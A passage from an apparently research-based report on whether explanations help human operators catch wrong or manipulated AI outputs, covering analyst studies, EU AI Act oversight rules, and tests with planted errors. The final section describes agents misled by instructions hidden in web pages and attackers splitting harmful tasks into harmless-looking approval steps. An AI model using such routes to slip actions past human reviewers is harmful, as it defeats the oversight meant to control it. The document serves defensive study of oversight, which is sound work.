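Nyre-Yu and colleagues conclude that the tool was little used and did not improve accuracy. The first conclusion is reasonable, although with two openings in eight events, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 65%. The data do not support the second, because analysts opened explanations for only four events in total, and the published figures record whether they agreed with the classifier, not whether they were right. The analysis also left out the 2,817 alerts that nobody promoted, which would include any attack that an analyst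 wrongly dismissed. The study compared a new explanation display with an old one, so it had no period without explanations.

The times that events stayed open are just as hard to interpret. For events where analysts opened an explanation, the average rose from 85 minutes before the new tool to 724 minutes after it, but a single event that lasted almost a day caused most of that increase.

### Why analysts preferred other evidence

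The tool's placement was part of the problem. Analysts could see the classifier's label in their main incident system but had to open a second program and expand a menu to see the explanation. The researchers held a training day, but some analysts missed it and later gave that as their reason for not using the tool. Only one of the 11 analysts completed a survey about the tool.

A better location might not have solved the problem, because the explanation covered why the classifier had reached its result, while the analysts wanted to know whether the file was dangerous. The classifier was only one of several detectors, which often gave conflicting results. Working out the reason for one detector's result took time that an analyst could spend examining the file itself. The files that reached analysts were also the hard ones, because software blocked the obvious malware automatically.

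The explanation was also difficult to check because it used feature names such as "pdf text keyword view" and didn't show which part of the PDF had triggered each feature. Analysts had to open the file and search for that part themselves. This fits the view that people use an explanation only when it makes checking easier.

Researchers who worked inside another security operations centre also saw analysts repeatedly collecting evidence from several systems. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes the AI assistant the researchers built in response, which gathers that evidence and drafts a report but leaves the decision to the analyst.

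The Sandia team found more interest among the people who maintain the classifier. Three of them said in interviews that they look for wrong predictions, work out the correct label and decide whether to add the file to the training data. Their job includes finding out why the classifier made a mistake, but they wanted more than the tool offered, including a confidence score, definitions of the features and each feature's importance across the whole model.

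The main maintainer trusted the analysts' decisions more than the model's. But the analysts usually agreed with the model, so their agreement may be weaker evidence that a label is right than the maintainer assumed.

### Judging alerts with and without SHAP

In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) made the comparison that wasn't possible with the Sandia logs. Their 159 participants, mostly students rather than analysts, reviewed "alerts", or cases that a classifier had labelled positive, and accepted or rejected each label. The wrong labels were ordinary errors rather than the result of manipulation.

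In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates judged alerts that a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They answered after seeing five facts about the person and the model's confidence score, then answered again after seeing a SHAP explanation of the same case. They were right 59% of the time without SHAP and 61% with it. A further test indicated that any true difference was smaller than five percentage points, which is stronger evidence than failing to find a difference. However, the test treated 978 pairs of answers as independent, although each student gave several.

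In the second experiment, 57 people, mainly graduate students, judged predictions about pupils' mathematics grades from 13 facts. Weerts and colleagues again found no significant difference, but this result is much less precise than the first. The odds of a correct answer with SHAP could have been anywhere from half to 2.6 times the odds without it.

SHAP explanations changed what participants considered. For one pupil, 11 of the 29 participants who saw the explanation mentioned absences in their reasoning, compared with 2 of the 20 who didn't see it. Participants who saw explanations took more information into account without becoming noticeably better at spotting wrong alerts.

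After the first experiment, the students wrote group reports on how they had decided. They cited the facts of the case most often, followed by the confidence score. If SHAP's explanation seemed odd, they typically adjusted the confidence score mentally and used the result to judge the case. The researchers found this worrying because confidence scores often don't match a model's actual accuracy. The habit is even riskier with adversarial inputs, which can get very high scores.

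### Two experiments with fraud reviewers

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) tested explanations with three professional fraud analysts who reviewed real purchases from an online retailer. The retailer's model gave each purchase a risk score, and the analysts reviewed those with scores in the uncertain middle range, so they had no clear AI verdict to reject.

The analysts first saw transaction details alone, then details with the score, then both with an explanation. The explanation listed six features chosen by LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, an attribution method for decision trees. Half the purchases in the sample were fraudulent.

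| What analysts saw | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction details | 62.0% | 35.9% | 59.5 |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 44.6 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 50.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 43.0 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 45.7 |

Analysts seemed to work faster but less accurately when they saw the score. Adding explanations seemed to recover much of the lost accuracy, but none of the gains over the score alone was statistically significant.

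In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with the same analysts and retailer, but with purchases the analysts hadn't seen. To make it more like the real job, they set the share of fraud at 15%, as in the retailer's own review queue, and let analysts pass doubtful purchases to a senior colleague. Each condition had 500 purchases, compared with 200 or 300 in the first study.

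The researchers also estimated what mistakes cost the retailer. Approving a fraudulent purchase costs three times its price. Declining a legitimate one costs 0.8 times its price, because the retailer has a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing future business worth three times the price. By these estimates, an analyst without the option of asking a colleague should decline any purchase with more than a 21% chance of being fraudulent (0.8/3.8).

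They also added two sets of dummy explanations, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address. "Revenue lost" in the table is the cost of wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned.

| What analysts saw | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction details | 76.6% | 48.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
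| Details and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| With LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| With SHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| With random features | 82.7% | 38.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant features | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

This time the score made analysts faster and more accurate. Adding explanations slowed them down again and brought no measurable benefit. Analysts caught about ten percentage points less fraud with genuine explanations than with the score alone. Each condition contained only about 75 fraudulent purchases, so the drop could be due to chance, but it is no evidence that explanations help people catch fraud.

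The LIME results show why the choice of measure matters. Analysts who saw LIME explanations had the highest accuracy but also the highest losses, because they approved more purchases, both legitimate and fraudulent. Approving every purchase would have been about 85% accurate, better than any group, but would have lost about 13% of revenue, assuming that fraudulent and legitimate purchases had the same average price.

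The change in the fraud rate doesn't fully explain why the two studies disagree. Applying the first study's error rates to 15% fraud still gives analysts with explanations an accuracy of 78% to 81%, against 72% for those with the score alone. The bigger difference is that analysts who saw only the score did much better in the second study, so there was no lost accuracy for explanations to recover. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that an unrealistic amount of fraud may have upset the analysts' expectations in the first study. The first study's smaller samples may also have contributed.

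Both studies involved only three people, who always saw the conditions in the same order, so practice could have affected the results. In the second study, analysts saw the dummy explanations last, and by then they may have learned to ignore explanations.

The analysts recognised the dummy explanations as poor and rated the information on the screen much lower when they saw them, but their decisions were about as good as with genuine explanations. With genuine explanations, they said they were sure of their decision 27% to 36% of the time, compared with 24% for the score alone, although they performed no better than with the score alone. In interviews afterwards, they asked for explanations they could easily check against other data.

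### What analysts say they want

Other researchers have asked security analysts about explanations without measuring their decisions. Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 people and interviewed 24 analysts. Participants said they would accept an AI's outputs even when it was less accurate, as long as the explanations seemed relevant and backed by evidence. A survey can't show whether analysts behave this way at work, but if they do, an attacker who could produce a convincing explanation would benefit.

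Eriksson and Grov (2022), in *Towards XAI in the SOC*, showed ten people from security operations centres an alert about someone scanning a network, with explanations from LIME and SHAP. One said the explanations pointed to features they would never have thought of checking. But interviewees felt such alerts didn't explain enough to support a decision, and many wanted to know more about how the model worked as a whole.

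Analysts may not be able to judge an AI's reasons by comparing them with their own. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, gave 12 analysts six cases based on alarms from their own security operations centre. The analysts correctly decided whether the alarm was real 83% of the time, but only 39% of their justifications identified the actual cause. The study didn't test AI explanations, but its results cast doubt on the view that experts will reject an output when they see a bad reason for it, since these experts often made the right decision without knowing the right reason.

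### What analysts decide in simulations

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) reports the most favourable result for explanations. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each classified 16 simulated alerts as a real threat, a harmless anomaly or a false alarm. They were right 65% of the time with a confidence display, 71% with a short generated rationale and 78% with a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have changed the AI's recommendation. Accuracy was highest, at 82%, with a display that combined confidence with an optional rationale.

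In one counterfactual explanation, analysts read that the alert would have had lower priority if the sender's address were not on a list of known threats. Analysts can check whether the address is on the list, which may be why this type of explanation did well. It also took the most effort, scoring 58 out of 100 on a workload questionnaire, compared with 42 for the written rationale. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, adds that novices tended to trust the rationales too much.

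The experiment had no group without explanations or confidence information, and the published results don't separate alerts the AI got right from those it got wrong, so the higher accuracy may not mean that people caught more of the AI's mistakes.

*Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026) included deliberately misleading alerts in its simulation. Participants, not all of them professionals, were more likely to accept assertively worded recommendations than cautiously worded ones. Some who noticed an early mistake kept overriding the AI even after it improved. But everyone saw the alerts in the same order, so the study can't separate the effect of an early mistake from differences between people. It also didn't compare people who had explanations with people who had none.

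*ContextBuddy* (2025) gives analysts evidence for and against each type of intrusion without recommending an answer. This may reduce overreliance, but it leaves analysts no AI output to reject.

### Wrong verdicts with fitting reasons

The closest test of manipulated outputs is Microsoft's trial of its own AI agent, which checks emails that employees have reported as possible phishing. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), 167 professional security analysts each judged 25 real emails. One group of 52 had no AI, and another group of 56 saw the agent's verdicts and could open a file with its reasons. A third group saw neither verdicts nor reasons, but the researchers sorted their emails by the agent's verdict without telling them.

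The agent had been right about every email in the collection, so the researchers planted mistakes. Each analyst received one malicious email with a false "not malicious" verdict and one harmless email with a false "malicious" verdict. They also replaced the agent's justifications to match the false verdicts. For a phishing email that imitated Microsoft 365, for example, the researchers used the justification for a genuine Microsoft 365 email and made sure nothing in it obviously conflicted with the phishing email.

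The table compares the first two groups. For analysts without AI, "accepted" means they independently reached the same answer as the agent. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Agent's verdict | What analysts had | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not malicious | No AI | 65% | 17% | 1.34 | 0.28 |
| Not malicious | Verdict and reasons | 86% | 46% | 1.18 | −0.49 |
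| Malicious | No AI | 82% | 48% | 0.97 | −0.43 |
| Malicious | Verdict and reasons | 88% | 54% | 1.07 | −0.64 |

When the agent called a malicious email safe, analysts missed it 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts working alone. Analysts who saw a "safe" verdict also correctly cleared more harmless emails. Their ability to tell malicious emails from harmless ones (d′) changed little, and most of the difference came from a greater willingness to accept the verdict. When the agent called an email malicious, the differences from analysts working alone were small enough to be chance.

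The trial can't show how much of this was due to the reasons. Analysts with the agent also saw its verdicts and knew that 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct, which would make them more willing to accept those verdicts. The reasons were in a separate file, and the published results don't report how many analysts opened it.

The planted mistakes resemble the result of a successful attack, but nobody had tried to fool the agent. No published study appears to have compared how security or fraud analysts handle deliberate evasion with and without explanations. In deliberate evasion, an attacker alters a file, email or transaction until the AI passes it.

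Explanations may not reach analysts in such cases, because an attack that evades a detector often raises no alert. At Sandia, analysts did sometimes review files that the classifier had labelled benign, but Microsoft's product automatically closes emails that the agent labels safe, so no one sees them. Bono supports this practice on the grounds that analysts tend to agree with those verdicts anyway and reviewing them takes time. But the analysts in the trial still caught 54% of the malicious emails that carried a false "not malicious" verdict, and automatic closure would have let all of them through.

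## What overseers of deployed models can take from this

Overseers can change things that operators can't, such as what the screen shows and how many outputs each person reviews. They can also test how often operators catch wrong outputs, rather than assume that an explanation will help.

### What the law expects of human reviewers

The European Union's AI Act sets detailed rules for "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. The current text of *Article 14* on the European Commission's website requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. The design must also help them "remain aware" of automation bias.

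Article 14 doesn't explicitly require an explanation of each decision. It mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what reviewers might use, and sets no minimum rate at which reviewers must catch wrong outputs. Knowing about automation bias may not be enough to prevent it, since wrong advice has misled even physicians trained in how AI works.

The rule is more specific for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the organisation using the system acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

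The Act's right to an explanation belongs to the person affected by a decision. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, that person can ask the deployer (the organisation using the system) to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This explanation comes too late to help an operator reject the output, but it could still expose some manipulation. For example, a loan applicant would notice a false figure for their own income. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the consumer group BEUC, calls for explanations good enough for people to challenge decisions effectively. However, someone who benefits from a manipulated decision has no reason to ask for an explanation.

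In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards were late.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 14, for uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14, for regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 |

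The date for Article 86 comes from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, and the July regulation didn't change it. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear how far people can use the Article 86 right before then. Most high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules take effect will be covered only if their design later changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

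Detailed guidance is still incomplete. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only which systems count as high-risk. The law firm Arthur Cox points out that, under this draft, adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of that category. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a non-binding guide to human oversight for use until the European standards are ready.

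One of those standards could require more than awareness. The draft in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from Germany's standards body, DIN, has separate clauses on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it. DIN took public comments on the draft until 7 October 2026. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes regulators' choice between simple checklists and expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works.

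In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, lists "Transparency and explainable AI improve human oversight" as a flawed assumption. It argues that explanations mostly clarify routine decisions and may not reveal when a system faces a case it can't handle. It cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants and were less accurate when wrong recommendations came with easily understood explanations. Yet the same document recommends that systems give operators a confidence score and a clear rationale. A rationale may help with audits and appeals, but the experiments in earlier sections give little reason to expect it to protect against wrong outputs.

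### Why laboratory rates may not carry over

In most experiments, including Nguyen's, people see far more wrong outputs than they would at work, where an operator might go weeks without seeing a manipulated one.

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that trained radiologists and airport security officers also miss targets more often when targets are rare.

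The main cause seems to be a change in how much evidence people require before reporting a target. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people find fewer of them, raise fewer false alarms, and decide faster that nothing is there. For an operator, the equivalent would be accepting more outputs of every kind.

This effect doesn't appear in every task. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no sign of it in a fairly easy medical search task, even among novices. It can also depend on feedback. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments, including several in which people became more reluctant to report rare targets only if they learned after each case whether they had been right. This is probably because feedback shows people how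 rare the targets are. Operators who seldom learn the outcome might therefore be less affected than laboratory participants. The size of the effect could also differ because judging an AI's output isn't the same as searching an image.

A hypothetical example shows why the rarity of manipulated outputs matters. Suppose an AI produces 10,000 outputs, of which 10 are manipulated and the rest are correct. One operator rejects 60% of the manipulated outputs and 5% of the correct ones. A more sceptical operator rejects 80% and 10%, respectively.

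| Operator | Manipulated outputs caught | Right outputs rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 99.9% |
| Rejects 60% and 5% | 6 | about 500 | 95.0% |
| Rejects 80% and 10% | 8 | about 1,000 | 90.0% |

Accuracy is again misleading, because the operator who does nothing scores highest. The sceptical operator catches two more manipulated outputs but also wrongly rejects about 500 more legitimate ones, or 250 for each extra catch. If each wrongful rejection takes five minutes to sort out, that is about 21 hours of work per extra catch. This could be worthwhile if the manipulated output is a lethal dose, but not if it is a misfiled photograph.

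The example also shows how a rejection rate measured in a laboratory can mislead. The first operator, whose d′ is about 1.9, would catch only 60% of manipulated outputs at work. With the same d′ but a lower threshold for rejecting, that operator would reject 80% of manipulated outputs and about 15% of correct ones. The many attacks in a laboratory study might lower the threshold in this way, and the study would then overstate the operator's rate at work.

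Laboratory studies differ from work in other ways. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and seven used a simulated AI. Most also had people decide before seeing the AI's advice, whereas many workplace displays show it immediately. Changes intended to improve people's reliance on AI helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six.

Employers also influence what operators reject. The EDPS describes a Polish system that sorted job seekers into categories. Advisers had the authority to override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this. The EDPS also cites experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, who were no more likely to follow fair AI recommendations than unfair ones and tended to put their employer's interests above fairness. An operator who recognises a wrong output may still accept it if rejecting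 it would cause trouble with a manager.

### Testing operators with known wrong outputs

An overseer can measure how often operators reject wrong outputs by planting some and counting the rejections. Airports have done this for years with threat image projection, which adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs to the images of passengers' bags. Screeners get immediate feedback, and the system records how many of the fake threats they detect.

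At many airports, EU rules require screeners whose detection rate for fake threats falls below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they can return to work, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). At the European airport in the study, screeners detected 88% of the fake threats on average.

That figure may overstate how well screeners would detect real threats. The researchers had 51 professional screeners rate 600 of the images. After adjusting for the mix of images, the researchers found that 34% had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images that showed the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those that showed it in a bag. If screeners caught every unrealistic image, their detection rate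 for the realistic ones would be only about 82%. The researchers still think the system serves its purpose, because most of the images look real.

An overseer of an AI system could adapt this method in four steps:

1. Choose past cases with a known right answer and replace the AI's output with a wrong one. Change the explanation to match, as an attacker would.
2. Put these cases in the normal queue without marking them, and make sure that accepting one can't affect a real patient or customer.
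3. Record whether the operator accepts or rejects each one, then reveal that it was a test.
4. Measure how often the same operators reject outputs known to be right.

Without the last step, an operator could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Microsoft's trial with phishing emails shows that the first step is feasible, since the researchers planted false verdicts with matching explanations. Each analyst saw only two of these verdicts, enough to compare groups but too few to assess an individual.

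A test with few planted outputs gives only a rough estimate of how often an operator rejects them. If an operator rejects 60% of 20 planted outputs, the 95% margin of error is about 21 percentage points. With 100 planted outputs, it falls to about 10 points. An overseer could also show explanations with a random subset of the test cases, which would provide the comparison missing from many studies of real work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the rejection rate from 60% to 70%, the overseer would need about 350 planted outputs with explanations and 350 without, so the test would have to pool results from a whole team.

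Planting manipulated outputs may also make people better at finding real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of 250 ordinary trials. In one version, half the students also did 50 extra trials scattered among the others, all containing a T and followed by feedback, which raised the overall share of trials with a T to 25%. These students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Grouping the extra trials in the middle, with a T in half of them, also helped.

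In a further experiment, people looked for both Ts and Os. The benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the extra trials. Eye tracking suggested that people had learned to look for the features of the letter they saw most often, rather than to search more thoroughly. Operators who practise on known attacks may likewise get better only at spotting those attacks. Overseers should vary the planted outputs and hold some types back from practice, to test whether operators can spot attacks they haven't practised on.

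Other studies are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments in which only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, but they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did no better than having two people screen each image.

A second reviewer can also help in the invented example. If two people each reject 60% of manipulated outputs and 5% of correct ones, and either can stop an output, together they catch about 8.4 of the 10 manipulated outputs and reject about 970 correct ones. That is slightly better than the sceptical operator but takes twice the staff. These figures assume the two make mistakes independently, which is unlikely if both see the same misleading explanation.

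Regulators have started to recommend planted errors. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests regularly introducing "red team" anomalies and recording how quickly and accurately operators respond, but only where this won't harm individuals or operators' performance. The checklist is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, not a test of legal compliance. It also suggests tracking how often operators override the system, but that number means little by itself because it includes both caught errors and rejections of correct outputs.

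### What to show or change

Overseers have several alternatives to per-decision explanations, and most of the evidence for them comes from studies of ordinary errors.

| Option | Support | Cost | What an attacker could still affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | About as helpful as explanations in Bansal's experiments | Little reading time, but people may lean on the score | The score, since adversarial inputs can get very high ones |
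| Similar cases | In Nguyen's study, a four-point gain on attacked everyday images but a ten-point loss on dogs | Time to compare cases, and access to cases the organisation may show | The input, so that the closest cases support the wrong answer |
| Checkable sources | Kim's participants accepted 68% of wrong answers with sources and 78% without | Time to open and read them | Any source the attacker can edit |
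| Judgement recorded first | Designs that made people think first cut acceptance of wrong suggestions from 64% to 48% in Buçinca's study | The operator does the task every time | Data that both the operator and the AI use |
| Automated screening of inputs | One of Zhang's filters caught about 99% of attacked images | False alarms and regular updates | The attack, since adapting it cut detection to between 3% and 17% |
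| Explanations for maintainers | LIME exposed a classifier's reliance on snow, and maintainers at Sandia wanted more explanations | Skilled staff, and delay while wrong outputs do harm | The model or the explanation method |

Having operators record their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer is probably the most promising change when they can do the task themselves. It gives them something to compare with the AI's answer, as the intensive care doctors had when they stopped most of the unsafe doses. It would help much less with dog breeds, where most people have no reliable answer of their own. Doing every task twice would defeat much of the purpose of using an AI, so an overseer could require a prior judgement only for high-stakes cases and a random sample of the rest. The sample would also show how well operators perform without the AI, which the EDPS recommends testing periodically.

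Sources are most useful when they come from a system the attacker can't reach. For the altered lactate value, that would mean linking to the laboratory's system rather than to the patient's record. Most of Kim's participants never opened a source, so it may help to show the source's figure beside the AI's version.

Confidence scores are easy to provide and useful for ordinary errors, but a high score shouldn't exempt an output from checking if an attack is possible. Explanations that show similar cases need testing on the categories people find hardest to tell apart, because that is where these explanations did harm.

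The research on rare targets implies that automated screening can also give operators more reason to look carefully, because attacks are more common among the outputs it flags. If a filter flagged 99% of manipulated inputs and 1% of the others, it would flag about 110 of the 10,000 outputs, of which 10 would be manipulated. The operator reviewing them would find an attack in about one case in 11, rather than one in 1,000. If attackers adapted so that the filter caught only 16.5% of their inputs, it would flag about two of the 10. Operators might check the other eight less carefully because the filter had passed them, so overseers should include unflagged outputs in their tests.

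Explanations seem better suited to maintainers than to operators, because maintainers have time to compare many decisions and look for a shared fault. They can also inspect the model and run several explanation methods on it, which makes a fault harder to hide. These checks won't stop an attack on a single case, and maintainers may still miss a fault they aren't looking for.

### Approving the actions of language-model agents

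A language-model agent carries out tasks by taking actions such as sending emails, editing files or making payments. Some agents ask a person to approve certain actions first, often showing a generated rationale with the request. That person has to accept or reject a single AI output, so much of the evidence above is relevant. But that evidence comes from people judging labels, answers and recommendations, so applying it to actions is an inference.

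Microsoft's 2025 trial is the closest match, because analysts reviewed a working agent's verdicts and often accepted false "not malicious" ones. However, they were judging the agent's conclusions about emails, not deciding whether it should take an action.

In Zheng's small 2026 pilot, people noticed recommendations that broke their own instructions more often than factual errors they had to look up. An approval screen might therefore work better if it showed the user's instructions beside the exact action, such as the recipient and amount of a payment. The user can check those details directly, but the agent's rationale may be persuasive even when an attacker has misled the agent, for example with instructions hidden in a web page.

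If an agent takes 10,000 actions and only 10 are manipulated, a person who has to review every one faces the same rarity problem as the operators in the earlier example. If the agent instead asks for approval only on the 500 actions that would be hard to undo, and these include all 10 manipulated ones, the share of manipulated actions rises from 0.1% to 2%. A reviewer who rejects 5% of legitimate requests would then wrongly reject about 25 instead of 500.

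The saving depends on sorting the actions correctly. An attacker who knows the rule could split a harmful task into steps that look easy to undo, such as changing a supplier's bank details before a routine payment. Overseers can test for this with planted requests, as long as the software stops approved test actions from taking effect. The tests should include sequences of harmless-looking steps, because a person who reviews each step separately may not notice that together they cause harm.
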